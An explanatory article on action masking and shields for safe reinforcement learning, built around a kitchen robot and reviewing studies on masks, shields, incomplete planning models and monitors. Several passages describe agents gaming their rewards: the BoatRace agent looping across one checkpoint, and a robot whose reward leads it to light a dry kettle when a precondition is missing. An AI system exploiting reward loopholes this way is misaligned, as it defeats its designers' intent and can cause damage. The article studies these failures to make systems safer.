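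It is unclear whether the agents had any mask in the second case. The main text describes a test without true masks, which suggests that the agents could choose any action. But the results table lists the score under "predicted" masks, and an appendix attributes the collapse to the lack of a trained validity predictor. If the software used an untrained predictor, it would have blocked actions more or less arbitrarily, and the score would show the effect of a bad mask instead of no mask.

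The average score of −0.9 suggests a bad mask. Craftax deducts 0.1 for each lost point of health, so an agent that loses nine points of health and achieves nothing scores −0.9. All three network designs averaged this score, each over about 41,000 episodes. Invalid actions in Craftax do nothing, so an agent choosing among all 43 actions would probably earn an achievement occasionally by chance. The score is therefore weak evidence about the effect of removing a mask altogether.

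In a cleaner test in 2020, Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask in the strategy game µRTS and then let them play without it. Episodes last at most 200 steps, and every agent had scored 40 with the mask.

| Map | Return without the mask | Invalid choices of unit per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 17.4 | 150 |

The decline in return is fairly mild. On the three larger maps, these agents still did far better than agents trained with penalties. But on the 16×16 map, these agents chose an invalid unit in more than 80% of their turns. They still collected resources because an invalid choice in µRTS wastes only a turn. A robot that lit the hob under an empty kettle in even a few per cent of its turns would soon ruin the kettle.

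Two more studies trained agents with a shield and then removed it. A shield is a run-time filter that uses a model of how the world changes to look ahead for danger. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent plays a two-player version of the game Snake, and the shield blocks moves with more than a 1% risk of a collision. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without the shield. The agent trained without a shield won 870, and the agent trained with one won only 698. With the shield on, they won 913 and 906 respectively. So adding the shield only at run time worked as well as using it throughout, but using it only in training was worse than never using it.

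The same study tried to teach the agent about blocked moves by giving it a penalty of 100 for each one, without carrying out the move. In the kitchen, this would lower the robot's estimate for `light_hob` in s₁ without burning out a kettle. The number of wins without the shield rose from 698 to 776, still below 870. The study suggests that the agents struggled because a blocked move often comes several moves before the collision it would cause. A flame under a dry kettle does harm at once, so the penalty might work better there, but the study didn't test such a case.

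In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) got better results by removing the shield gradually. Their agents learned six partially observable grid-world tasks, with the shield applied as an action mask. The researchers counted safety violations over 5,000 episodes and averaged the counts across the tasks.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
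|---|---|---|
| never used | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| kept on | 0 | 0 |
| switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

In this study, agents that suddenly lost the shield did better than agents that had never had one, which is the opposite of the Snake result. One likely reason is that Carr and colleagues let their agents continue to learn after switching off the shield. Another is that rewards in these tasks are so rare that agents without a shield often failed to learn the task.

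In the gradual version, the software applied the shield with a probability that fell from 1 to 0, so the agent could occasionally take a forbidden action and learn from the negative reward. This works only where such violations are acceptable, for instance in a simulator. Carr and colleagues recommend it for shields that are stricter than necessary, where a violation is unfortunate but not critical. The reward must also reflect the harm. If the robot isn't penalized for burning out a kettle, it won't learn to check for water as the mask fades out.

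### Predicting the mask

If the true mask is available in a simulator but not on the real robot, the network can learn to predict it. Zabounidis and colleagues add a small output for each action that estimates the probability that the action is valid in the current state. During training, the true mask restricts the policy and provides the labels for training these outputs. At run time, the software allows an action if its estimated probability is above 0.5.

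This restored the return in Craftax to 43.2, compared with 43.9 for agents trained without any mask. Zabounidis and colleagues reached 43.2 with a training loss that weighted each error by how much it would change the policy's choices. A standard loss that concentrates on hard examples gave only 21.2.

The predictor also improves how the network represents the state. To predict whether descending is valid, the network has to represent staircases differently from corridors, which masked training alone does not require. With the true mask available at run time, the strongest network scored 48.8 with a predictor and 45.6 without. The other two network designs did not benefit from the predictor, so the gain may depend on the architecture.

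A predicted mask is a weaker safety measure than its accuracy suggests. The predictors were right about 99% of the time, but with 43 actions this still means about four wrong entries in every ten states. The loss also weights each action by how often the policy chooses it, regardless of harm, so a rarely chosen action gets little weight even if it would set the kitchen on fire. A designer concerned about `light_hob` would have to weight errors by the damage they cause and set a stricter threshold than 0.5 for that action.

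### Keeping the mask after training

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* concludes that a shield must stay on after deployment, whether or not the agent trained with one. Research on filters for continuous control has reached similar conclusions. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may come to depend on its filter and perform badly without it, but adds that this is not a problem if the filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns strategies that rarely trigger it.

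*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a proof that filtering during training does not lower final performance if the filter is permissive enough. A kitchen mask that blocked `fill` would not be permissive enough, because the robot could then never boil water. In the paper's experiments on two tasks, a filter with strict guarantees prevented every violation during training.

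Training without a mask does not reliably teach an agent to avoid forbidden actions either. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent trained without a shield to cross a world with lava. Its reward reached a reasonable level, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training. Penalties are added to the other rewards, so an agent can do well on average while sometimes taking forbidden actions.

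If the mask was on all year, a year in which the kitchen robot never lit the hob under an empty kettle would therefore reveal little about its policy. If a software update then dropped `has_water` from the precondition model, the robot might light the hob under the next empty kettle. Engineers can check for this in advance, without damaging anything, by logging the probability the policy gave `light_hob` before masking in each state where the mask blocked it.

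## What a correct mask guarantees

While the mask is on, its protection does not depend on the policy. If the mask has a 0 for every hazardous action in every state, masking reduces the probability of each hazardous action to zero, whatever probability the policy gave it. The robot therefore never takes a hazardous action, even if its policy is untrained or a mistake in the reward gives it points for burning out kettles.

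The guarantee also covers exploration, provided that the software chooses exploratory actions only from those the mask allows. Many Q-learning programs replace the best action with a random one in, say, 5% of steps. If the programmer applies the mask when choosing the best action but draws the random one from all six actions, the robot will eventually light the hob under an empty kettle.

### What the guarantee assumes

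The argument above relies on five assumptions, and each of them can fail in the kitchen.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The model includes every action that can be hazardous. | The model has no entry for ordinary arm movements. The arm brushes against the hob's knob and lights the gas under an empty kettle. |
| The preconditions include the safety conditions. | `has_water` is missing from `light_hob`, so the mask allows the robot to light the hob under an empty kettle. |
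| The software reads the predicates correctly. | Somebody has left a heavy spoon in the empty kettle. The scale shows the extra weight, and the software sets `has_water` to true. |
| Nothing relevant changes between the check and the action. | A person empties the kettle and puts it back after the software has computed the mask but before the robot turns the knob. |
| The mask allows at least one action. | Excess preconditions block all six actions while an empty kettle stands on the hob. The software picks one at random, and it happens to be `light_hob`. |

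Oswald and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to the actions that their precondition model covers. The planner that Weld and Etzioni described in 1994 depends on stronger assumptions: that the agent starts with complete and correct information, that only the agent changes the world, and that every action is a single indivisible step with predictable effects. A person who empties the kettle between the scale reading and ignition violates the second assumption. Engineers can shorten that interval by reading the scale again just before ignition, but they cannot eliminate it, because the robot needs a moment to turn the knob.

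### Harm that takes several steps

The robot can ruin the kettle even if all five assumptions hold. In state s₃, the kettle is on the lit hob with water that has not boiled, and the door is open, so L(s₃) = {`on_hob`, `has_water`, `lit`, `door_open`}. The mask is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1), and the last entry allows the robot to leave the kitchen. Leaving does no immediate harm, but the door locks behind the robot. With a litre of water in the kettle and 1 kW of heat reaching it, the kettle boils dry in about three quarters of an hour. The flame then heats an empty kettle, although every action the robot took was applicable and harmless when it took it. An untrained policy choosing uniformly among the five allowed actions would leave with probability 1 in 5 at each step.

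*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same problem with a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, so its controller must avoid every state from which it can no longer prevent the fall.

A mask can do this if there is a set of states G with four properties:

1. The starting state is in G.
2. No state in G is harmful.
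3. In every state in G, the mask allows at least one action.
4. From a state in G, every allowed action leads only to states in G, and this includes unlikely outcomes.

If such a set exists, no masked policy can cause the harm at any step. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The starting state s₀ is in G by property 1. Suppose the state sₜ after t steps is in G. By property 3 there is an allowed action, so the masked policy is well defined and chooses one. By property 4, every state that can follow is in G, so sₜ₊₁ is in G. The agent therefore stays in G forever, and by property 2 it never reaches a harmful state.

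The starting state needs its own check. *RECREG* (2026), a method for shielding an agent with a backup policy, assumes that all initial states satisfy the safety constraint. If an engineer switches on the kitchen robot while a flame is already burning under an empty kettle, the base case of the induction fails.

To find G for the kitchen, assume for now that the kettle does not run dry while the robot is in the room. None of the six actions makes `has_water` false, so the planning model agrees with this. The harmful states are those with a lit hob and no water. An obvious candidate for G is therefore every state in which the hob is off or the kettle has water. This set fails property 4, because once the robot is outside, the water boils away and nobody turns off the gas. States with the robot outside and the hob lit have to go, which leaves two kinds of state in G:

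- the robot is in the kitchen, and the hob is off or the kettle has water
- the robot is outside, and the hob is off

It remains to check the actions. `fill` adds water and `turn_off` puts out the flame, so both keep the robot in G. `place_on_hob` and `pour` change neither `lit` nor `has_water`. `light_hob` makes `lit` true, but its preconditions ensure that the kettle has water. Only `leave_kitchen` can lead out of G, and it does so exactly when the hob is lit. The modeller must therefore add "not `lit`" to its preconditions:

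```
(:action leave_kitchen
   :precondition (and (door_open) (not (lit)))
   ...)
```

The mask in s₃ becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), and the robot has to turn off the hob before it can leave. Property 3 holds because `fill` and `place_on_hob` have no preconditions. The run is over once the robot is outside the kitchen, so doing nothing counts as the only allowed action there.

Other sets also have the four properties. For example, a mask that never allowed `light_hob` would keep the robot among the states with the hob off, where no kettle would burn out but none would boil either. The union of two such sets also has the four properties, as long as the mask allows every action that stays within the union. So there is a largest such set, and the mask built from it blocks the fewest actions.

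### Shields

With six actions, a person can find G by hand. For a shield, software finds G using a safety specification and a model of how the world changes, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. They treat the problem as a game between the agent and its environment, in which the environment may choose any outcome the abstraction permits at each step, however improbable. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid harm forever, whatever the environment does. It is the largest possible G.

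*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, describes an algorithm that finds this region by working backwards from the harmful states, which it marks as dangerous. In each round, it also marks every state from which the environment can force the agent into a dangerous state. It stops when a round adds no new states, and the unmarked states are the winning region. The computing time is proportional to the size of the model.

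This lets us drop the assumption that the kettle never runs dry while the robot is in the room. Suppose the kettle holds four cups, `fill` fills it to the top, `pour` removes one cup, and every step that ends with the hob lit boils away another. The kettle stays on the hob and the door is open. A state consists of the number of cups (0 to 4), whether the hob is lit and whether the robot is inside, which gives 20 states. The two states with a lit hob and no water are harmful.

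In the first round, the algorithm adds the state in which the robot is outside, the hob is lit and one cup is left. The next three rounds add the same situation with two, three and four cups. The fifth round adds nothing, because a robot in the kitchen with at least one cup left can still turn off the hob. The winning region has 14 states. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead into this region. For a robot in the kitchen with a lit hob and boiling water, that gives the following mask:

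| Cups left | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | `fill`, `place_on_hob`, `light_hob`, `turn_off`, `pour` |
| 2 | `fill`, `place_on_hob`, `light_hob`, `turn_off` |
| 1 | `fill`, `turn_off` |

`leave_kitchen` is absent from every row, which confirms the precondition "not `lit`". The planning model could not express the restrictions in the last two rows, because `has_water` is true for one cup as well as for four. A modeller could add predicates for the number of cups and write the same restrictions as preconditions. The robot would then need no look-ahead while it worked, because someone would have done that reasoning in advance.

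Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example of a tank that holds 100 litres of hot water. The tank must not overflow, and the controller must wait at least three seconds between opening and closing the inlet valve, in either order. Up to 2 litres flow in each second. If nobody draws water, the level can rise by 6 litres before the controller may close the valve again, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 litres. The game for this tank has 602 states, and the software computed a shield in less than a second.

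A shielded agent provably never violates the specification and always has an action available, as long as the real environment behaves in a way the abstraction permits. The shield also provably blocks no more than it must. For each blocked action, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, the action would create some risk of a later violation, no matter what the agent did next.

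The abstraction may be crude, but it has to include everything that can happen in the real environment. If a stronger burner boiled away two cups per step, the kitchen shield would let the robot wait with two cups left, and the kettle would be dry one step later.

A shield can give the learning software the same kind of input as a precondition mask. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* uses a model to compute the risk of every action in every state, then passes the learner a list of ones and zeros at each step.

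#### Benefits and drawbacks

Könighofer and colleagues name two main benefits of shielding. A shield with absolute guarantees prevents every violation during training and use, and it often reduces the experience an agent needs, especially when rewards are rare. In one of their demonstrations, a drone delivers packages while a second drone tries to collide with it. The shielded agent had no collisions and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about the same reward.

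The main drawback of a shield is that it depends on a model. It can keep the drone out of any state labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle. The computation can also become too large. Current methods handle models with billions of states, but Könighofer and colleagues expect that real applications may need far more. A shield can also slow learning, since visits to unsafe states may help an agent generalise, and a strict shield may block the best route.

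A second demonstration shows that too strict a shield can reduce reward. Wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course in each cell, and the shield limits the risk of a crash over the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. With the zero-risk shield, the drone flew all the way around a building. With the 3% or 5% shield, it learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

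Shields that tolerate some risk can let an agent exceed the risk limit, because small risks add up. In an example from the review, the specification limits the probability of failure to 10% within four steps. Action A is free of risk, and action B fails 10% of the time. The shield allows B at every step, because the agent could choose A from then on and stay within the limit. But an agent that chooses B four times in a row has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, probability of failure.

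Some researchers try to look ahead without a transition model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia et al., 2026) describes a network that learns from single-step safety scores to estimate the probability that a whole behaviour, such as driving to the next junction, will finish without a violation. On the larger of two maps, the shielded agent committed 87% fewer violations during training than an unshielded agent with the same behaviours, and 83% fewer than one trained with adjustable penalties. The researchers assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors.

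The safety estimate covers only the time until the behaviour ends. If the kitchen robot had a "drive to the hall" behaviour, it would end at the door without a violation, and the network would learn to rate it as safe even if the hob is still lit.

### Preconditions that refer to the past

The preconditions so far describe only the current state. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, also let them refer to what has happened before. Suppose the kitchen robot has no way to sense a flame, so the software cannot evaluate "not `lit`". The modeller can use the robot's own record instead and let it leave if it has turned off the hob and not lit it since, or if it has never lit it:

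door_open ∧ ((¬light_hob S turn_off) ∨ ⊟¬light_hob)

Here `light_hob` and `turn_off` are true at the steps when the robot takes those actions. S means "since", and ⊟ means "at every step so far". The precondition of `turn_off` needs the same change because it also contains `lit`. A record of the robot's own actions won't show that a person has lit a hob.

The software keeps the truth value of each part of the formula from the previous step and updates it with the current readings, so it does not have to store the whole history. The work per step depends on the length of the formula but not on how long the robot has been running.

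Varricchione and colleagues prove that learning with such a mask reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. They add the stored truth values to the state, so the policy again needs only the current state. An optimal policy for the enlarged problem is optimal among all policies that obey the mask. Storing n values can multiply the number of states by up to 2ⁿ, although the network needs only n more inputs. Computing a shield can take much longer, because the time may grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification.

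The theorem assumes that at least one action is always available. It also takes the designer's conditions as given. If the designer forgot to require that the hob be off, the theorem would still hold, but the optimal policy might leave the gas burning.

A second theorem shows that for every shield there is a history-based mask that allows exactly the same actions, if the mask has access to the same information, including the state of the shield's abstraction. The proof constructs the mask from a finished shield, so it does not help a designer who does not already have one. In the water-tank example, the handwritten condition for opening the valve includes "level at most 93", and someone has to work out that limit by looking ahead. Varricchione and colleagues recommend their masks when safety rules translate directly into conditions on actions or when no abstraction is available, and shields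 when the rules concern how the system may evolve.

Another experiment used a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot must not give alcohol to children or serve anyone a second drink, but it cannot tell children from adults and has no memory of whom it has served. The mask has separate inputs for age group and past servings, and it blocks the forbidden servings. A comparison agent that received extra rewards for following the same rules broke them a median of 164.5 times over ten runs.

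### When masking costs no reward

A mask only removes actions, so the best masked policy can't achieve a higher return than the best unmasked one. The two returns are equal if and only if some optimal policy for the original task uses only allowed actions. If such a policy exists, the agent can still follow it under the mask. Conversely, if the best masked policy matches the best unmasked return, it is itself an optimal policy that uses only allowed actions.

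In the kitchen, this depends on the reward. Suppose boiling is instantaneous, and the robot earns 10 points for its first cup of hot water and loses 1 point for every action until it leaves. Without the new precondition, "not `lit`", the best policy is `fill`, `place_on_hob`, `light_hob`, `pour`, `leave_kitchen`, which earns 10 − 5 = 5 points. With it, the robot also has to take `turn_off` and earns 4. The mask lowers the best score by one point only because the reward doesn't include damage to the kettle. If the reward subtracted 20 points for a ruined kettle, leaving with the hob lit would score −15, so the optimal policy would turn off the hob anyway and the mask wouldn't lower its score.

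A loss of reward can therefore mean that the mask is too strict or that the reward function leaves something out. When the mask is too strict, the loss can range from a single step to the whole reward.

The condition concerns the best possible policy, which the agent still has to find. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. The argument requires that the learner can see any internal state the shield has and that the restrictions do not change over time. It therefore does not cover the method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which keeps adjusting the shield as new data arrive.

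### Harm through allowed actions

The kitchen mask prevents only one harm, a flame under an empty kettle. If the reward is one point for every cup poured, the robot learns to pour, refill and boil again all day. The model doesn't require a cup under the spout, so boiling water runs across the worktop and onto the floor, where it may scald somebody. The mask is still sound, because it blocks every action it was built to block.

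Varricchione and colleagues used a mask to correct for a faulty reward in BoatRace, a small test environment in which a boat is meant to sail clockwise around a track. The boat loses 1 point per step and gains 3 each time it reaches a checkpoint while moving clockwise. It can therefore gain a point every two steps by moving back and forth across one checkpoint, and the unmasked agent learned to do this. The mask allowed each move only if the boat had last passed a suitable checkpoint. With the mask, the agent learned to complete laps, although the designers already knew about the loophole when they wrote it.

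Weld and Etzioni raised the same problem for planners. A planner accepts any plan that reaches the goal, and goals rarely include what should stay intact. In one example, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed and leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. They concluded that the planner needs explicit constraints against harm.

They considered three alternatives. A utility function could rank all outcomes, but the planner might have to compare every possible plan to find the best. An agent could prove in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless, but this would take too much computation. Engineers could build safe reactions into the agent by hand, but they would have to redo the work for every new goal and for every user with a different idea of harm.

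Their `dont-disturb` constraints, which forbid making a given statement false, take priority over the user's goal, so the planner rejects any task it cannot complete without violating one. But the constraint "the hob is off or the kettle has water" would not stop the kitchen robot from leaving with the hob lit. No listed effect of `leave_kitchen` makes the statement false, and the planner treats the agent's actions as the only source of change, so it does not predict that the water will boil away.

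Weld and Etzioni also define a weaker constraint, `restore`, which works better here. It requires a statement that was true at the start to be true again at the end, unless the goal requires it to be false. With "the hob is off" as the statement, the planner tries to add `turn_off` to the plan. Weld and Etzioni expected tidying up to be easy in kitchens because most actions there are reversible, but `leave_kitchen` is not, so the planner has to put `turn_off` before it. If the planner finds no way to clean up, it drops the constraint and carries out the plan anyway.

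A mask does not solve the problem of harm through inaction, which Weld and Etzioni also left largely unsolved. If a person lights the hob under an empty kettle, the mask allows `turn_off`, but the robot may keep choosing `place_on_hob` until the kettle burns out.

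## Hazardous actions allowed by missing preconditions

Modellers should expect to leave out preconditions such as `has_water`, because nobody can list every condition that an action depends on.

### The qualification problem

McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) calls the difficulty of listing every precondition the qualification problem. His example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. Adding more conditions soon makes the rule for using a boat almost impossible to apply, and a reader can still think of others.

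In the kitchen, before lighting the hob, the robot should also check that no tea towel lies over the burner, that the kettle isn't an electric one with a plastic base, and that the room doesn't smell of gas. The planning model cannot express these conditions, since none of its five predicates covers towels, plastic or gas. A modeller who thought of these conditions would have to add predicates and find sensors to ground them.

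McCarthy proposed a rule, which he named circumscription, that a program should assume nothing prevents an action unless the facts it has imply an obstacle. For example, a program with no information about a leak concludes that a boat is usable, and drops that conclusion if somebody tells it about one. He stressed that the conclusion is a conjecture, correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account.

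A precondition mask relies on the same conjecture, because it allows an action as soon as all the written conditions are true. But a mask cannot drop the conjecture. If the robot's camera shows a towel on the burner, the mask still allows the action, because no precondition refers to towels.

Probabilities don't solve the problem either. McCarthy pointed out that people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they consider bridges or sea monsters, so they have no list of possibilities to attach probabilities to. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, accept that experts cannot guarantee a complete model but observe that they can often mark where it may be incomplete. A modeller can mark `has_water` as a possible precondition and estimate how likely it is to matter. This helps only with conditions that the modeller has thought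 to question.

### Error rates in planning models

Nguyen and colleagues describe domain modelling as "laborious and error-prone" but give no error rate. Counts of errors in handwritten models are hard to find, but *Text2World* provides one for domain models written by language models. The language models received a general description of each domain, the meaning of each predicate and a short account of each action. They had to work out the preconditions and effects.

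The researchers examined 101 domains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had seen two worked examples. Only 24 domains were correct. Another 12 were not valid PDDL, and 65 contained semantic errors. The researchers classified 91 such errors, including these four kinds:

| Error | Number | Share of the 91 |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient or incorrect precondition | 27 | 29.67% |
| Superfluous precondition | 10 | 10.99% |
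| Deficient or incorrect effect | 26 | 28.57% |
| Superfluous effect | 6 | 6.59% |

Errors that may cause a mask to allow actions it should block were therefore nearly three times as common as preconditions that were merely unnecessary. The exact ratio of missing to unnecessary preconditions is unknown because the first row combines missing conditions with wrong ones.

In another test, spelling out the preconditions and effects in the descriptions reduced GPT-4o's errors but did not eliminate them. Its score for preconditions, which is lowered by both missing and superfluous conditions, rose from 49.3 to 55.3 out of 100. Files with invalid PDDL appear to score zero, and about 40% of its files were invalid with either kind of description. If so, the average score among valid files rose from about 82 to 92.

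These language models are now old, and newer ones do better on a related task. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* tested models on 12 planning domains into which earlier researchers had introduced errors by randomly adding or removing preconditions and effects. Even though it was told that each domain was flawed, the best model, GLM 5.2, missed 17% of the errors on average, but 93% of its proposed edits were correct. The scores don't separate missing preconditions from other errors. The models also had to use existing predicates, so they could not have proposed a condition about tea towels.

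Some evaluations measure separately whether a learned model allows too much or too little. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) describes a program that learns planning models from recorded data. It uses precision and recall to compare the next states that a learned model predicts with those of the true model. Low precision means a planner may produce invalid plans, and low recall means it may overlook valid ones. The program learned nine of 14 domains perfectly in every setting. In the other domains, a wrong effect can lower both scores, so they don't separately count missing and excess preconditions.

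A model learned from data can also lack preconditions if the data show only what the robot did. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) learns planning models from images. Its planning success fell to 0% in both test domains when the researchers withheld evidence about which actions were unavailable.

All of these evaluations use a reference model as ground truth. If the reference model is missing a necessary safety condition, an exact copy of it still gets a perfect score.

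### More accidents during exploration

Without the `has_water` precondition, the mask in state s₁ changes from (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1). The barely trained robot from the earlier example gave `light_hob` a probability of 0.40 before masking. The allowed actions now have a combined probability of 0.80, so rescaling raises the probability of `light_hob` to 0.50. The robot is therefore more likely to light the hob under the empty kettle with this mask than with no mask.

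Rescaling shares out the probability of the blocked actions, B in total, among the allowed ones. A hazardous action h that the mask allows therefore ends up with

π_m(h | s) = π(h | s) / (1 − B)

Suppose a robot in a given state has ten equally likely actions, one of which is hazardous. A mask blocks five harmless actions but allows the hazardous one because of a missing precondition. The robot visits the state 20 times without changing its policy.

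| Mask | Chance of the hazardous action per visit | Chance of at least one in 20 visits |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 87.8% |
| with the missing precondition | 20% | 98.8% |
| correct | 0% | 0% |

The second column follows from the formula with B = 0.5. The third column is 1 − 0.9²⁰ for the unmasked robot and 1 − 0.8²⁰ for the robot with the incomplete mask. On average, the unmasked robot first takes the hazardous action on its tenth visit and the masked robot on its fifth.

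An incomplete mask can still reduce the total risk if it blocks enough other hazards. Let H be the combined probability of all hazardous actions before masking, H_b the part of H that the mask blocks, and B the combined probability of all actions it blocks. After masking, the robot takes a hazardous action with probability (H − H_b) / (1 − B). This is lower than H exactly when H_b / H > B, that is, when the mask blocks a larger share of the hazardous probability than of the total probability.

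If two of the ten actions were hazardous and the five blocked actions included one of them, the mask would block half of the hazardous probability and half of the total, so the risk per visit would be 20% with or without it. A mask that mostly removes useless actions can therefore raise the risk in a state even if it also removes some dangerous ones.

These calculations cover one state and a fixed policy. A mask usually speeds up learning, so the robot may need fewer visits to the state before its policy settles. It may also learn that the hazardous action earns no reward and stop choosing it. Whether an incomplete mask causes more accidents over a whole training run depends on how often the robot reaches the state and what it learns from the reward there.

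### Rewards that favour the hazardous action

The reward can also teach the robot to use the gap. Suppose the engineers give the robot 1 point when the kettle's thermometer reaches 100 °C, instead of rewarding it for a cup of hot water. Each use of `fill` costs 0.1 points for water and time. The other actions are free, the run ends when the thermometer reaches 100 °C, and the reward doesn't include damage. From s₁, the robot can earn the point in two ways:

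| Actions | Return | Correct mask | Mask without `has_water` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fill`, then `light_hob` | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | allowed | allowed |
| `light_hob` under the dry kettle | 1 | blocked | allowed |

The best policy fills the kettle when the mask is correct, but lights the hob under the dry kettle every time when `has_water` is missing. Discounting would make the difference larger, because a dry kettle heats up faster and the robot earns the point sooner. During exploration, the robot lights the dry kettle only by chance, but the accident rate rises towards 100% as the robot gets better at its task.

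The reward in this example is badly chosen, but a better one would not necessarily protect the kettle. If the robot is rewarded for pouring a cup of hot water, it has to fill the kettle, but it can do so before or after lighting the hob. Both orders use the same actions and can earn the same return, so the robot has no incentive to choose the safe order unless the reward penalises damage to the kettle.

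Masking makes it more likely that the reward leaves out the damage. Stappert and colleagues note that masking invalid actions removes the need to penalise them. In their paint shop, where an agent moves items in and out of storage lanes, the mask prevents the agent from storing an item in a full lane or retrieving one from an empty lane. Dropping the penalties is reasonable if the mask is correct, but if a precondition is missing, neither the mask nor a penalty protects against the action it should have ruled out.

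### Why tests can miss the gap

Many tests of a masked agent count how often it violates a precondition. If the test uses the same model and sensor readings as the mask, this count is always zero, because the mask blocks every action the test would count. Such a test misses accidents caused by a missing precondition, which happen when the written precondition is true but the correct one is false.

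Oswald and colleagues define an action as legal if and only if its own precondition function returns 1. If the modeller leaves `has_water` out of the preconditions for `light_hob`, lighting the hob under a dry kettle is legal under this definition. Han and colleagues instead record a violation when a step involves a state that breaks a written domain constraint, which they keep separate from the preconditions. If a constraint requires a lit hob to have a kettle with water, they would count the dry kettle as a violation even with `has_water` missing from `light_hob`. They would not count it if the modeller had left the rule out of both the constraints and the preconditions.

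The return, the other usual measure, can also be misleading. In the thermometer example, removing `has_water` raises the best return from 0.9 to 1. An engineer comparing the two versions of the model would see a higher score, no violations and a log in which `light_hob` always succeeds.

Test plans for the planning model have a similar weakness. Only a negative plan, which the model should reject, can reveal a missing precondition, so someone has to write a plan that lights a dry kettle. A modeller who forgot the `has_water` precondition may well not think of that test.

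*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* shows that passing a test suite may prove little about whether a domain is correct. The paper includes results for a symbolic program that searches for the smallest set of edits that makes every test pass. The program passed all the tests but identified only 41% of the inserted errors on average, partly because different sets of edits can satisfy the same tests. GLM 5.2, a language model given only the flawed domain, found twice as many errors but passed only 82% of the tests.

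Trial runs can reveal a missing precondition if the dangerous state comes up. Suppose the robot finds an empty kettle on the hob in one run out of 200 and always lights it. In 100 independent test runs, the chance that this never happens is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. The testers would need 598 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They could need far fewer runs if they set up unusual starting states, but they would again have to think of the right ones.

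### Experiments with deleted preconditions

A direct way to measure the danger would be to delete preconditions from a correct model one at a time, train an agent with each resulting mask and count the accidents. A limited search found no published experiment of this kind. Several studies, including the work on domain repair, delete parts of planning models for other purposes.

In *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, Pereira (2020) tested programs that infer an agent's goal from its actions. He removed information from complete models and marked the removed items as possible preconditions and effects, so the programs had a record of where the model might be incomplete. They would have no such record for a precondition that someone forgot to include.

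Planning research on incomplete models also tends to treat mistakes as harmless. In Nguyen and colleagues' formal model, an action taken without its true preconditions leaves the state unchanged, so a planner can make a plan more reliable by adding backup actions that may not work. In a real kitchen, a robot that takes an action without its true preconditions may burn out the kettle. The plan could still score well, because Nguyen and colleagues measure a plan by the probability that it reaches its goal.

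A masking experiment would therefore need to count accidents separately. This is easy in a simulator, which can check whether the hob is lit under an empty kettle without using the planning model.

### Damage penalties

Designers can keep a penalty for damage in the reward even when they expect the mask to prevent the damage. The penalty has no effect if the mask is correct. If a precondition is missing, the penalty discourages the robot from taking the hazardous action, and the drop in its return may alert an engineer.

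The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the advantage of taking the risk. In the thermometer example, let d be the penalty and p the probability that lighting a dry kettle leads to damage that the software detects. The hazardous policy then earns 1 − pd on average, compared with 0.9 for the safe one, so the penalty works only if pd > 0.1. If p is 0.05, a penalty of 1 point is too small, and it would have to be more than 2.

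The robot may also need many accidents to learn from the penalty. In all eight of Han and colleagues' tasks that involved placing queens on a chessboard or colouring a graph, agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian broke a rule in every training episode. Those agents had no mask, so the robot might learn faster from a penalty that only has to cover one gap in its mask.

In another experiment, they trained agents on a single forbidden move. The penalised agent became less likely to make that particular move, while the agent with known preconditions became less likely to make four related moves, because its software could infer that they were also forbidden. A robot that learns from penalties may therefore have to discover related hazards separately, such as a dry kettle and a dry saucepan.

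A damage penalty covers a gap in the model only if it comes from a separate measurement, such as a sensor or a person reporting a burnt kettle. Han and colleagues computed the penalties and the violation count from the same labels, so a hazard outside the written constraint would have brought no penalty.

### Independent hazard monitors

A monitor can stop some accidents before they do serious damage. A kettle's base stays fairly close to 100 °C while the kettle contains water, so a separate sensor could close the gas valve if the base reached 150 °C, regardless of which actions the mask allowed.

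Such a monitor doesn't need a list of causes. It would act if the robot never filled the kettle, if the kettle leaked, or if the water boiled away after the robot had left. Designers still have to anticipate the harm, and this monitor does nothing about a towel on the burner. But a list of harmful outcomes is usually much shorter than a list of everything that can cause them.

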